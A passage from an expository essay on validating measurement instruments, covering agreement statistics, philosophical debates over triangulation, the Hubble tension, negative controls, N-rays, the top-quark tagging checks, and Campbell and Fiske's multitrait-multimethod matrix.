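Bland and Altman plot each difference against the average of the two readings to look for errors that grow with the target. A slope suggests that the instruments differ in gain. But Stevens and colleagues show that a slope also appears when one instrument has more random error than the other, and again only repeat readings can distinguish the two causes. They prefer to fit a model and calculate, for each true value, the *probability of agreement*, which is the chance that two readings fall within the acceptable difference. Suppose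 two scales each have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 kg, and the second scale's average reading matches the first's at 70 kg but rises by 1.05 kg for every extra kilogram on the first. If a difference of up to 3 kg is acceptable, the scales will agree 97% of the time for a person of 70 kg, but only half the time for a person of 130 kg.

### Instruments that share no unit

When two instruments use different scales, such as a questionnaire scored from 0 to 60 and a rating from 1 to 5, the tester cannot meaningfully subtract one reading from the other. The tester has to rely on correlation instead, and needs to know how much random error has lowered it.

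Random error adds to the variance of each set of scores but, if the errors are unrelated, not to the covariance between them. Reliability is the share of the variance that repeats, so

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

The corrected correlation estimates how strongly the repeatable parts of the two scores are correlated. It is the observed correlation divided by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For the courtesy ratings and the word-association test in the first section, it is .13/√(.82 × .28), or .27. For Bland's meters, the repeat readings give reliabilities of about .98 and .97, and the correction raises the correlation from .94 to .97.

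The correction is accurate only if the reliability estimates are accurate. If two tests correlate at .65 and the tester estimates both reliabilities at .60, the formula gives 1.08, which is impossible for a true correlation. Either the reliability estimates are too low or the tests share a temporary source of error, such as the mood of people who took both on the same day. Even a corrected correlation of 1 would not prove that either test is valid, because the correction does not remove consistent errors, such as those caused by a lasting habit of agreeing with every statement.

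### How much agreement is worth as evidence

Agreement supports the accuracy of two instruments only to the extent that inaccurate ones would have disagreed. Suppose two accurate instruments agree 90% of the time (random error accounts for the disagreements) and two instruments with unrelated biases agree 10% of the time. Agreement is then 0.9/0.1 = 9 times as likely if the instruments are accurate as it is if they have unrelated biases.

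Now suppose that biased instruments share the same bias half the time, and that when they do, they agree as often as accurate ones. The chance that biased instruments agree becomes 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the ratio falls to 0.9/0.5, or 1.8 to 1. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

| Chance that biased instruments share their bias | Chance that biased instruments agree | If they agree, ratio in favour of accuracy | If they disagree, ratio against accuracy |
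|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 5 | 8.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |

Even a 10% chance that two instruments share a bias nearly halves the value of their agreement as evidence, but barely affects the value of their disagreement. A tester who is unsure whether the instruments are independent should therefore take disagreement seriously and be cautious about agreement.

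These ratios multiply the tester's starting odds that both instruments are accurate. If the starting chance was one in four (odds of 1 to 3), a ratio of 9 raises it to 75%, but a ratio of 1.8 raises it only to about 38%.

A third instrument that could share the same bias hardly helps. If all three agree, the ratio is 0.81/(0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01), or about 2. If the third instrument can't share the bias, the ratio is 1.8 × 9, or about 16.

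The 10% figure for unrelated biases depends on the limit for agreement that the tester chose at the start. If each instrument's error could be anything up to 50 units in either direction, with all values equally likely, two unrelated errors will be within 5 units of each other about 10% of the time. They will be within 30 units about half the time, so with that limit, agreement can't favour accuracy by more than about 2 to 1, however independent the instruments are. The calculation also assumes that the instruments respond to the target at all, which the next section covers.

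### Supporting a result or assessing the instruments

The calculation above is a version of what philosophers call the *no-coincidence argument*: it would be surprising if different procedures gave the same wrong answer. Basso (2022), in *Measuring the social world*, distinguishes this argument from another use of agreement, in which researchers compare instruments to assess and improve them.

One of her examples is income inequality. Surveys underestimate it, partly because very rich people rarely take part. Tax records are better for top incomes, though they also have errors, especially for low incomes. Economists therefore use the gap between surveys and tax records to estimate how much top income the surveys miss, and correct for it. Another is the prevalence of migraine. Questionnaires may underestimate how long headaches last, since people take medication or sleep through them, whereas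 a doctor interviewing them can ask about this.

In both cases the researchers start with a reason to expect the instruments to disagree. They predict how a known difference between the procedures affects the results, correct for it, and see whether the results move closer together. Basso argues that this reasoning avoids the objections to the no-coincidence argument, because the comparison tests the researchers' expectations about their procedures, not the results. It also supports a more modest conclusion, that a procedure fits the definition of what it is meant to measure.

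I think she is right about errors that differ between instruments. Two wrong instruments may agree by coincidence, but a correction worked out in advance is less likely to close the gap between them by chance. Researchers lose this advantage if they choose the correction after seeing the gap, since almost any gap has some correction that would close it. The method also doesn't reveal errors that both instruments share. If rich people hid the same income from the tax authorities and the survey, comparing the two sources would not show that it was missing.

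Kuorikoski and Marchionni (2016), in *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena*, also defend using agreement between methods to support results. They see *triangulation*, their word for measuring one thing by several methods, as a way to control for each method's biases. They treat full independence between methods as an ideal and hold that agreement gives less support the more sources of error the methods share.

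Independence also depends on what the tester is trying to measure. fMRI brain scans track blood oxygen, while MEG scans track the currents that neurons produce. Kuorikoski and Marchionni regard them as fairly independent evidence that a brain region is active. They are much less independent as evidence that someone is, say, recalling a memory, because both then rely on the same assumptions about what each brain region does.

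According to Kuorikoski and Marchionni, what researchers already know determines whether they learn more about the result or about the methods when the methods agree. The better they understand the methods, the more agreement supports the result. But researchers must not count the same agreement twice, first as evidence that a method is reliable, and then, because the method is reliable, as further evidence for the result.

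### Is one good instrument enough?

The philosopher Robert Hudson, the best-known critic of triangulation, holds that it has no value as evidence. In Kuorikoski and Marchionni's account of his argument, a researcher with one reliable method doesn't need any others, and adding more unreliable methods doesn't help a researcher who has no reliable one.

Agreement between methods with independent errors is evidence that they are right only if each method is better than guessing. Suppose that a test gives the correct answer to a yes-or-no question 70% of the time, and that both answers are equally likely beforehand. If three such tests with independent errors all give yes, the chance that they are right is 0.343/(0.343 + 0.027), or about 93%. If each test were right only 50% of the time, that chance would still be 50%.

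The first half is more persuasive. A single test that is right 95% of the time is better than three agreeing tests that are each right 70% of the time. If a laboratory can afford either to study one instrument thoroughly or to buy two more that it barely understands, it may do better to study the one. But a second instrument is still useful. If one of the 70% tests agrees with the 95% test, the chance of a correct answer rises to about 98%. The laboratory also needs some reason to believe the 95% figure, which may require comparison with another instrument.

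Hudson accepts comparisons for that purpose. Castellani notes in *Convergence strategies for theory assessment* that Hudson interprets Jean Perrin's thirteen ways of determining Avogadro's number as calibration. On this reading, the other methods checked a primary one rather than directly supporting the number. This is close to Basso's second use of agreement, so for someone testing an instrument, the disagreement with Hudson is smaller than it first appears.

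He also objects that if independence is what matters, a researcher could triangulate with a single method by repeating it. Kuorikoski and Marchionni accept this, provided the repetitions are independent, which requires a method with no systematic error. For example, when a researcher estimates a population's average from unbiased random samples, more samples are the best evidence, and adding a different method would only make the estimate worse. But it is difficult to know that a method has no systematic error.

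### When instruments disagree

Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, makes a more practical objection. Agreement among independent methods may be good evidence, but methods usually disagree, and scientists have no general rule for weighing the conflicting results.

Stegenga's example is how influenza spreads. Clinicians tended to think it spread only by contact and large droplets, since outbreaks rarely spread over long distances and hospital staff seldom caught it without close contact with a patient. Other scientists thought it could travel through the air, citing mathematical models, some animal studies and an outbreak on a grounded aeroplane. Health officials had to choose between cheap surgical masks and expensive fitted ones. The British guideline of 2007 appealed to the "balance of evidence" but, as Stegenga complains, did not say how the evidence had been weighed.

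Kuorikoski and Marchionni reply that researchers should be only as confident in a conclusion as they are in the weights they give to each method. If they have no basis for choosing any weights, they should suspend judgement. Counting how many methods support each conclusion does not avoid the problem, because it gives every method equal weight.

That reply leaves the officials without an answer about masks. Stegenga's objection is less damaging when the purpose is to test instruments, because finding a disagreement means the test has worked. Researchers then have to find the source of the disagreement.

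### The Hubble tension

Astronomers face a disagreement of this kind about the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe is expanding today. If the constant is 70 kilometres per second per megaparsec, a galaxy one megaparsec (about 3.26 million light years) farther away recedes 70 km/s faster.

One way to find the Hubble constant is to compare the distances of galaxies with their speeds. Astronomers measure nearby distances by geometry and use them to calibrate Cepheids, stars whose rate of pulsation reveals their true brightness. They then use Cepheids to calibrate supernovae, which are visible much farther away. The other way starts from the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe. Cosmologists fit their standard model, called ΛCDM, to the pattern in this radiation and calculate how fast the universe should be expanding now.

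The H0 Distance Network collaboration, whose work is presented in *The Local Distance Network* (Casertano, Anand and colleagues, 2025), has the most precise result from nearby measurements. ISSI's *A Global Astronomical Collaboration Achieves a 1% Precision Measurement* gives the value as 73.50 ± 0.81. For the microwave background, Nanowerk (2026) puts the best current estimate at about 67.2, and Astronomy Now's *Is the Hubble Tension Resolved?* (2025) gives 67.4 from the Planck satellite, with a margin of 0.7%. If that margin is one standard deviation, the Planck and Distance Network values are about 6.5 standard deviations apart, so random error is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

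| Source of the value | Hubble constant (km/s per megaparsec) |
|---|---|
| Microwave background, best current estimate | about 67.2 |
| Microwave background, Planck | 67.4 ± 0.5 |
| Nearby distances using red giants | about 69 |
| Nearby distances, 2025 study with two space telescopes | 70.4 ± 2.1 |
| Nearby distances, H0 Distance Network | 73.50 ± 0.81 |

The 2025 study's value is about 1.4 standard deviations from both Planck's and the Distance Network's. It is uncertain enough to agree with both, so it can't be used to tell which is correct. Nor does it show that the tension has disappeared, as Astronomy Now suggested it might have after the study. Averaging the Planck and Distance Network values, weighted by their precision, doesn't resolve the disagreement either, because the result, 68.9 ± 0.4, looks very precise but is inconsistent with both.

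One possible explanation is a systematic error in the nearby distances. *The Disunity of Robustness* (Forgione, 2025) describes how astronomers tested whether light from neighbouring stars was blending with that of Cepheids, making them look brighter and therefore closer than they are. This would make the measured Hubble constant too high. The James Webb Space Telescope, which separates crowded stars better than the Hubble telescope, confirmed the earlier Cepheid measurements. It also confirmed the lower values of the constant from red giants, stars that reach a known maximum brightness, so the nearby methods still disagreed with each other.

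Forgione proposes tracing such disagreements by changing one step at a time. Astronomers would keep the same supernovae and data processing, replace only the Cepheids with red giants, and see how much the result changes. They would then compare the result with those from methods that avoid this chain of distances, such as timing the delays between multiple images of one quasar. He cautions that these alternatives are still too imprecise to reveal small errors.

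The Distance Network did something similar on a larger scale. Its members voted on which distance indicators to use and which variations to try before they calculated anything, according to an announcement from the astronomy centre CASSA. Their analysis accounts for the uncertainties the methods share. Removing Cepheids, red giants or supernovae changed the result only slightly, and *From Distance Ladder to Network* (Ozulker, 2026) reports that it stayed stable across more than 30 variations. An error in any single method is therefore an unlikely explanation, though these checks could still miss an error common to nearly all of them.

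Another possibility is that the two approaches measure different things. The approach based on nearby galaxies measures how fast our part of the universe is expanding, and if that part were unusually empty, those galaxies would recede faster than average. Both measurements could then be correct. In the standard model, however, such regional differences should be much too small to explain a gap of 6 km/s per megaparsec.

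The remaining possibility is new physics. Calculating today's expansion rate from the microwave background requires ΛCDM, so if that model is incomplete, the result has a systematic error even if the satellite worked perfectly. Exame's *Por que a expansão do Universo não 'fecha a conta'?* (2026) reports on a proposal by Karsten Jedamzik, Levon Pogosian and Tom Abel, who simulated how weak magnetic fields in the early universe would have pushed matter into clumps, making hydrogen form sooner. Cosmologists use a length imprinted in the microwave background as a ruler, and earlier hydrogen formation would make that ruler shorter than they assume. Correcting for this would raise the calculated expansion rate towards the value measured nearby. The data give the idea some support, but not enough to confirm it.

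## Checking whether readings change when the target changes

Suppose two pressure gauges on a gas tank both read 4 bar. They may be working, or both needles may have rusted in place the last time the tank held 4 bar. The no-coincidence argument can't distinguish these cases, because needles that stuck at the same pressure will agree without any coincidence.

A tester might start with odds of 4 to 1 that both gauges respond to pressure, which is a chance of 80%. Suppose that working gauges agree 90% of the time and that random error separates them the rest of the time. Gauges stuck at the same value always agree. Agreement is therefore slightly more likely if they are stuck, so it lowers the odds that they work to

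4 × 0.9/1 = 3.6

More agreement at the same pressure only makes this worse. After ten agreements the odds are 4 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 1.4.

Now the tester lets out half the gas and looks at the gauges again. If they work, there is a 90% chance that both will show a clearly lower pressure. If they are stuck, a lower reading is possible only if someone misreads the dials or jolts the needles loose, which has perhaps a 5% chance. Seeing the readings fall after one earlier agreement therefore raises the odds to

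3.6 × 0.9/0.05 = 64.8

That is about 65 to 1, or a 98% chance. If the readings stay at 4 bar, the odds become 3.6 × 0.1/0.95, or about 0.38 to 1, and the chance that the gauges work drops to about 27%.

The change has to be large compared with the random error. Suppose the tester lets out so little gas that working gauges would show a visible drop only 30% of the time. Seeing a drop would then raise the odds that the gauges work to only about 22 to 1, and seeing no drop would barely lower them.

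Stuck sensors contributed to the crash of an Airbus A320 near Perpignan on 27 November 2008. The sensors measured the angle at which air met the aircraft. According to FlightGlobal, maintenance workers had rinsed the aircraft three days earlier without protecting the sensors, and water got into at least two of the three and froze at cruising altitude. The French accident investigator BEA found that two of them stopped moving in level flight. A working sensor hardly moves in level flight either, so the fault was easy to miss. The crew then slowed the aircraft for a low-speed check, which should have changed the readings. They didn't know that ice had blocked the sensors, and the aircraft stalled. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that all seven people on board died.

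### Insensitive scores that still vary

A gauge that is completely stuck can't produce a misleading correlation. Its readings have a standard deviation of zero, and the correlation formula divides by that standard deviation, so the correlation is undefined. In correlational studies, insensitivity takes less obvious forms than a constant reading.

One of these involves a narrow range of targets. If two of the electronic scales from the first section, whose readings drift upwards by 0.2 kg per degree, are used in a room where the temperature varies between weighings with a standard deviation of 5 °C, they share an error with a standard deviation of 1 kg. Each scale also has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 kg. If the scales work and people's weights have a standard deviation of 15 kg, the readings correlate at .999. If both platforms come loose, so that only temperature affects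 the readings, they still correlate at .80.

Someone who weighs a varied group could tell a correlation of .999 from one of .80. But in a group of jockeys whose weights have a standard deviation of only 1 kg, the working scales would correlate at .89, which is hard to distinguish from .80 in a small sample.

Scores can also depend on something that the targets share. Suppose two examiners mark the same essays for accuracy and then for style, but both mostly reward length. The two examiners' marks vary from essay to essay and correlate well, but each essay gets similar marks for accuracy and style because its length hasn't changed. Finding the fault requires essays of the same length that are good in one quality and poor in the other, such as a clumsy but accurate essay and an elegant one full of mistakes.

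### Negative controls

The simplest way to change a target is to remove it. A *negative control* is a case where the tester knows the target is absent, so a sound instrument should not detect it.

Staley (2004), in *Robust Evidence and Secure Evidence Claims*, imagines two particle detectors that work on different physical principles, placed so that a particle passing through one will almost certainly pass through the other. The second detector is so noisy that it has a 50% chance of giving a signal when no particle is there. When both give a signal at about the same time, the agreement looks like independent confirmation, but Staley calls it *spurious convergence* and considers it worthless as evidence.

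That is a little too strong if the noisy detector always responds to a real particle, because a signal is then still twice as likely with a particle as without one. In general, if an instrument gives a false alarm in a fraction *f* of the cases where the target is absent, a positive reading can favour the target's presence by at most 1/*f* to 1. The limit is 2 to 1 for a false-alarm rate of 50% and 100 to 1 for a rate of 1%.

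Estimating a low false-alarm rate takes many negative controls. If 20 controls produce no false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%, so a positive reading might multiply the odds that the target is present by only about 7. It takes about 300 controls without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

Negative controls can also test whether two instruments are causally independent. In another of Staley's examples, two detectors of different designs share a shield against unwanted particles, but some get through and set off both. Physicists can keep the particles they are looking for away from the detectors and count how often both still give a signal. If each detector gives a false alarm in 5% of 1,000 such runs, and the false alarms are independent, both should give one in the same run only two or three times. If this happens in 40 runs, the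 false alarms have a common cause. Unlike a list of shared steps, this check works even if nobody has guessed the cause in advance.

A negative control should resemble the real case in everything but the target. The biologists who saw mesosomes would not have found their error by preparing a sample without bacteria, because the false structures appeared only inside bacteria. For the same reason, a network of the same design with randomised weights can be a useful control for tools that examine AI models.

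A detector that never gives a signal passes every negative control, so the tester also needs cases in which the target is known to be present.

### Known differences and graded changes

A tester can often create a difference of known size between two targets. For example, a person can step on a scale, then step on it again holding a 5 kg weight. If the scale is accurate, the reading should rise by about 5 kg. If random errors have a standard deviation of 1 kg, one reading with the weight and one without are usually enough to show the increase.

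On a scale with a gain of 0.1, the reading rises by only 0.5 kg. To have an 80% chance of detecting this rise at the 5% significance level, the tester needs about 63 readings with the weight and 63 without it. The number of readings needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gain, so an instrument with a tenth of the gain needs 100 times as many.

Several graded changes are more informative than one. If the person holds weights of 5, 10, 15 and 20 kg in turn, the slope of the readings against the added weight gives the gain. A scale with a gain of 1.1 will rise by about 5.5 kg at each step. Graded changes also show where an instrument stops responding. A scale that can't read above 150 kg may be accurate for most people but give everyone above that weight the same reading.

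Sometimes the tester knows only the order of the targets. An instrument that does not respond to the targets will still put three of them in the right order by chance one time in six, and five of them one time in 120.

The tester should measure the targets in random order. Suppose the scale with the loose platform is in a room that warms by 1 °C between weighings, which raises its reading by 0.2 kg each time. The scale will then rank people perfectly if they happen to step on it from lightest to heaviest.

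### Keeping everything else the same

The warming room is a nuisance factor that changes along with the target. Such a factor can produce a difference between readings even when the gain is zero, and it can also hide a real response. Suppose someone puts on 2 kg between a summer clinic visit, when the room is at 25 °C, and a winter one, when it is at 15 °C. The drifting scale will give the same reading both times because the drop in temperature cancels the effect of the added weight.

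To separate the effects of the target and the nuisance factor, the tester has to change them independently. Suppose a clinic weighs a 30 kg child and a 70 kg adult in both a cool room (15 °C) and a warm one (25 °C). These are the readings in kilograms, with random error left out:

| Scale | Child, cool room | Child, warm room | Adult, cool room | Adult, warm room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifts but responds to weight | 29 | 31 | 69 | 71 |
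| Drifts and doesn't respond to weight | 69 | 71 | 69 | 71 |

If the clinic weighed children only in the cool room and adults only in the warm one, the adult would have the higher reading on both scales. In the same room, the child's and the adult's readings differ by 40 kg on the first scale and by zero on the second. Each person's readings differ by 2 kg between the two rooms on either scale, which is the effect of temperature.

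If the clinic can't weigh everyone in both rooms, it can toss a coin to choose a room for each person. Temperature will then add scatter to the readings, but it will not consistently raise or lower children's readings relative to adults'.

When a human observer takes the readings, their knowledge of the target is another nuisance factor. An observer who sees the target change may report a different reading because they expect one. Changing the target without telling the observer prevents this.

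### N-rays

In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist at the University of Nancy, announced the discovery of a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays. He detected it by eye, looking at first for slight changes in the brightness of an electric spark and later for a faint extra glow on a phosphorescent screen. According to the American Physical Society's *September 1904*, many other scientists soon reported seeing the rays, and hundreds of papers followed.

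The N-ray observations seemed to pass both tests. Observers agreed with one another, and their readings differed between targets. They reported that the sun, gas burners and metals gave off N-rays but wood did not, and that water blocked the rays but metals let them through. However, observers who knew what they were testing could have reported what they expected to see.

Many scientists saw no rays. Blondlot and his supporters replied that these scientists' eyes were not sensitive enough. Insensitive instruments can miss a real effect, so failures to see the rays could not settle the question.

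Robert Wood, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University who had failed to detect N-rays himself, visited Blondlot's laboratory in the summer of 1904. In one demonstration, an aluminium prism supposedly spread the rays into a spectrum, which Blondlot located by finding slightly brighter points along a phosphorescent strip. The room had to be dark, which let Wood remove the prism without anyone noticing. He asked Blondlot to repeat the observations, and Blondlot reported the same pattern. Wood also secretly swapped a large file, which was supposed to give off N-rays, for a piece of wood, and the observers still reported the rays.

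If the prism had been producing the spectrum, removing it should have changed what Blondlot saw. The sensitivity of Wood's eyes did not matter, because he was comparing Blondlot's reports with each other. The test showed that Blondlot's reports of a spectrum were not evidence for N-rays, though it did not prove that N-rays don't exist. The many confirmations were also weak evidence, because a common cause could explain them. The observers knew what Blondlot had reported and were looking for very faint changes.

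Wood described the visit in a letter that *Nature* published on 29 September 1904, writing that the "few experimenters who have obtained positive results have been in some way deluded". Within months almost nobody believed in N-rays, although Blondlot went on studying them for years.

One secret change was convincing here because Blondlot reported a specific pattern that depended on the prism. If the observer only has to say whether a target is present, the tester needs more trials and should toss a coin before each one to decide whether to remove the target. An observer who always reports seeing it will be right about half the time, and one who guesses has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row. The person talking to the observer should not know the result of the toss. Wood knew when the prism was missing and might have given it away by his manner, but any such hint would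 have helped Blondlot notice the change, so it doesn't weaken Wood's conclusion.

### The search for the top quark

Physicists can make similar checks on software by running it on data that do not contain the target. Staley describes how the Collider Detector at Fermilab (CDF) collaboration did this in 1994 while searching for the top quark, the last of the six kinds of quark to be confirmed.

The CDF physicists searched for top quarks in collisions between protons and antiprotons. A top quark almost always decays into two particles, a W boson and a b quark. The physicists had found 52 collisions with signs of a W boson and several energetic jets, which are narrow sprays of particles, and wanted to know which of these collisions had also produced a b quark. A b quark travels a short distance before it decays, so the tracks of its decay products start away from the point of collision.

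CDF had three algorithms for identifying, or *tagging*, such events. Jet vertexing searched for a second point where several tracks had started. Jet probability calculated the probability that all the tracks in a jet had started at the point of collision, and tagged the jet if that probability was very low. The d–φ algorithm looked for a characteristic pattern in the tracks' distances and angles. All three used data from the same apparatus, but each relied on some assumptions that the others did not.

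Jet vertexing tagged six events, whereas CDF expected about 2.3 if there were no top quarks. To check whether the six tags were genuine, the physicists looked at how often the other two algorithms agreed with jet vertexing on simulated top-quark events and on jet vertexing's false tags in a control sample.

| Events tagged by jet vertexing | Also tagged by at least one other algorithm | Also tagged by both others |
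|---|---|---|
| Simulated top-quark events | about 75% | about 30% |
| False tags in a control sample | about 20% | about 3% |
| The six events in the real data | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

The algorithms usually agreed about real b quarks and usually disagreed about false tags. The other algorithms shared five of the six tags in the real data, but they should have shared only about one if all six had been false. If each false tag had a 20% chance of being shared, independently of the rest, five or more out of six would be shared only about 0.16% of the time. That would happen about 53% of the time if all six tags were genuine, and about 13% of the time if four were genuine and two false. The agreement therefore makes it very unlikely that all the tags were false, but it does not rule out one or two mistakes.

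The false tags were probably not fully independent. CDF expected the other two algorithms to tag about 2.3 and 1.8 background events. If these figures refer to the same 52 collisions, each algorithm would tag about 4% of them by mistake, and together they would share about 8% of jet vertexing's false tags by chance. The actual figure was 20%, which suggests that some errors had common causes. This does not undermine the comparison, because CDF had measured how often the algorithms shared false tags rather than assuming they were independent.

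The agreement is evidence that jet vertexing finds b quarks. Staley calls this *second-order evidence*, meaning evidence that some other result is good evidence. The agreement does not show that the six events contained top quarks, because other processes also produce b quarks. CDF used only the jet vertexing tags in its main calculation and kept the other two algorithms as a check, so it did not count their agreement twice.

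The physicists also tested their method of calculating the top quark's mass on simulated background events, which contained no top quarks. The method still produced a very broad peak at about 140 GeV/c² (a unit of mass in particle physics). The seven candidate events in the real data gave 174 ± 10 GeV/c². Without the background test, someone could have mistaken any peak for a sign of a new particle.

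CDF combined this search with two others that looked for different signs of the top quark. *Evidence for top quark production in p¯p collisions at √s =1.8 TeV* (1994) gives a 0.26% probability that background alone would produce the combined result. It says that the data were too limited to establish the top quark firmly and that only some cross-checks supported the top quark interpretation. With more data, Abe and Akimoto (1995) reported for the collaboration in *Observation of Top Quark Production in p̄p Collisions* that the results differed from the expected background by 4.8 standard deviations.

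### When instruments agree that nothing is there

Insensitive instruments can also agree because they all miss a real effect. In *Two Senses of Experimental Robustness*, Karaca argues that agreement between results is trustworthy only if the procedures behind them are sensitive enough to changes in their inputs. Karaca calls this property *procedure robustness* and defines it as a procedure's capacity to keep performing its intended function when its inputs vary. A smoke alarm with a flat battery behaves the same way in clean air and in smoke, but it is not robust in this sense because its function is to sound in smoke.

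Suppose a patient has lost 5 kg, and three laboratories try to detect the loss using scales with a gain of 0.1, so that readings change by only 0.1 kg for each 1 kg change in weight. The random errors have a standard deviation of 1 kg, and each laboratory takes ten readings before the loss and ten after it. Since the average reading falls by only 0.5 kg, each laboratory has about an 80% chance of finding no significant change. If their random errors are independent, the chance that all three find none is 0.8³, or about 51%. With a gain of 1, all three would almost certainly detect the loss.

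A single insensitive step can have the same effect if every later analysis depends on it. The ATLAS experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, Karaca's main example, can store only a tiny fraction of the collisions it produces. One criterion for keeping a collision was an isolated electron with at least 25 GeV of energy at right angles to the beam. If a new particle produced only single electrons with less energy than this, and no other criterion kept those collisions, every analysis of the stored data would indicate that the particle was absent. To reduce this risk, the physicists used a wide range of criteria, based on different particles and energies.

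Researchers who find no effect should therefore check that their procedure would have detected one if it existed. For example, they can add a simulated signal of known size to the raw data and see whether it remains after selection and analysis.

Karaca's argument fits William Wimsatt's view of why discriminant validity matters. In a passage Karaca quotes, Wimsatt describes discriminant validity as an attempt to guarantee that agreement across methods and traits is "not due to their insensitivity to the variables under study". Karaca regards sensitivity as necessary but not sufficient, since procedures that respond well to their targets may still share other errors.

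In 1967, Bowen and colleagues measured how often a particle called the kaon decays into a positron and a neutrino. They used two methods with very different criteria for selecting events, and got rates of 2.0 and 2.2 per 100,000 decays. The theory they were testing predicted 1.6, which was within the uncertainty of their average. The results also stayed stable when they varied the criteria within reason. Karaca objects that they did not examine how strongly the two methods were correlated, so they had not shown that the agreement was genuine. They could have helped answer this objection by running both methods on events without this decay and counting how often both made the same mistake.

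### Which errors each test detects

The next table compares the tests for five types of error. It assumes that the instruments report in the same unit and that the tester has taken enough readings to average out random error.

| Error | Comparing instruments on the same targets | Changing the target and comparing readings | Measuring when the target is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset in one instrument | Detects it | Misses it, because the offset cancels | Detects it |
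| Offset shared by all instruments | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it |
| Wrong gain | Detects it if the other instruments have a different gain and the targets cover a wide range | Detects it if the tester knows the size of the change | Misses it |
| Zero gain | Detects it if another instrument responds and the targets vary | Detects it if the nuisance factors stay fixed | Detects it only if the reading is stuck at a value other than zero |
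| Response to a nuisance factor | Detects it if the factor affects the other instruments differently | Detects it if the tester also varies the factor while the target stays the same | Detects it if the factor is present during the control |

Neither the convergent nor the divergent test detects an offset that all the instruments share. We can detect such an offset in scales by reading them when they are empty, because we know the true load is zero. Many constructs have no known zero. We can't identify a person whose anxiety is certainly zero, for example, so we couldn't use this check to discover that every anxiety questionnaire gave scores 3 points too high. Comparisons between people would still be correct, but a clinic that treated everyone above a fixed score would treat too many people.

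## Running both tests in one design: the multitrait-multimethod matrix

Someone testing an anxiety questionnaire can't add a known amount of anxiety to a person and see how far the score rises. Psychologists usually have only correlations across people. Two tests may correlate because the traits are related, or because the tests share *method variance*, differences in scores caused by the way of measuring rather than the property measured.

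Measuring two traits with one method can't separate these explanations. Campbell and Fiske cite a 1957 study that used interviews to measure 57 people's attitudes toward their fathers, bosses and peers. Attitudes toward fathers correlated at .64 with attitudes toward bosses and .65 with attitudes toward peers, and attitudes toward bosses and peers correlated at .76. A general attitude toward authority could explain the .64 but not the other two correlations, because peers have no authority. The researchers also measured the same attitudes with a checklist of descriptive traits. The checklist and interview measures of attitudes toward bosses correlated at −.10, so the .64 probably came mostly from the interview.

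Measuring one trait with two methods doesn't work either. In a 1954 study of 125 people, observers rated each person's popularity during a group discussion and again during role play. The same observers also rated how "expansive" each person was, meaning how many others the person seemed to like. The two popularity ratings correlated at .66, which would pass as good convergent validity on its own, but popularity in the discussion also correlated at .66 with expansiveness in the role play. The popularity ratings therefore agreed with each other no better than with ratings of a different trait.

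Researchers therefore need to measure at least two traits with at least two methods to separate trait effects from method effects. The multitrait-multimethod matrix puts the correlations among all these measures in one table.

### Building the matrix

Campbell and Fiske explain the matrix with made-up data on three traits (A, B and C), each measured by three methods (1, 2 and 3). A1 is the score for trait A by method 1. Method 1 alone gives three correlations between traits (.51, .38 and .37). Adding method 2 gives three more within that method and nine between method 1 scores and method 2 scores. The reliabilities go in brackets along the diagonal.

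| | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (.89) | | | | | |
| B1 | .51 | (.89) | | | | |
| C1 | .38 | .37 | (.76) | | | |
| A2 | **.57** | .22 | .09 | (.93) | | |
| B2 | .22 | **.57** | .10 | .68 | (.94) | |
| C2 | .11 | .11 | **.46** | .59 | .58 | (.84) |

Method 3 adds three rows and columns, so the full matrix has 36 correlations and nine reliabilities. Each number belongs to one of four regions, depending on whether the two scores it compares share a trait, a method, both or neither.

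| Region | Trait | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability diagonal | Same | Same | A1 with itself, .89 |
| Validity diagonal (bold above) | Same | Different | A1 with A2, .57 |
| Heterotrait-monomethod triangles | Different | Same | A1 with B1, .51 |
| Heterotrait-heteromethod triangles | Different | Different | A1 with B2, .22 |

### Four criteria

Campbell and Fiske compare these regions using four criteria. The first is about convergent validity and the others are about discriminant validity.

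1. *Correlations on the validity diagonal should be significantly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing.* Here they are .57, .57 and .46.
2. *Each should be higher than the correlations in its row and column that share neither trait nor method.* The .57 for trait A passes easily, because the other values are .22, .11, .22 and .09. This seems a very low bar, but Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed it.
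3. *Each should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.* A1 passes, since .57 is higher than .51 and .38. A2 fails, because it correlates at .68 with B2 and .59 with C2. Campbell and Fiske thought such failures were typical of research on differences between people.
4. *The traits should be related in the same pattern whichever methods are used.* With method 1, A and B have the highest correlation (.51), and the other two pairs are lower and almost equal (.38 and .37). With method 2 the values are higher (.68, .59 and .58) but follow the same pattern, and so do the correlations between methods.

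The criteria depend on comparisons because a high value on the validity diagonal can be misleading. Trait A correlates at .67 between methods 2 and 3, compared with .57 between methods 1 and 2. But traits A and B also correlate more highly between methods 2 and 3, at about .42 compared with .22. The same-trait correlation therefore exceeds the different-trait correlation by only about .25 for methods 2 and 3, compared with about .35 for methods 1 and 2. Methods 2 and 3 probably share method variance, which raises all the correlations between them.

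### How much of a score comes from the method

A1 correlates at .51 with B1 but at only .22 with B2. The traits are the same in both comparisons, so Campbell and Fiske read the difference of .29 as a sign of method variance. This reading assumes that B1 and B2 are about equally reliable. If B2 had much more random error than B1, that alone would lower its correlation with A1.

A simple model shows what the difference measures. Suppose that each score is

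score = t × trait + m × method effect + error

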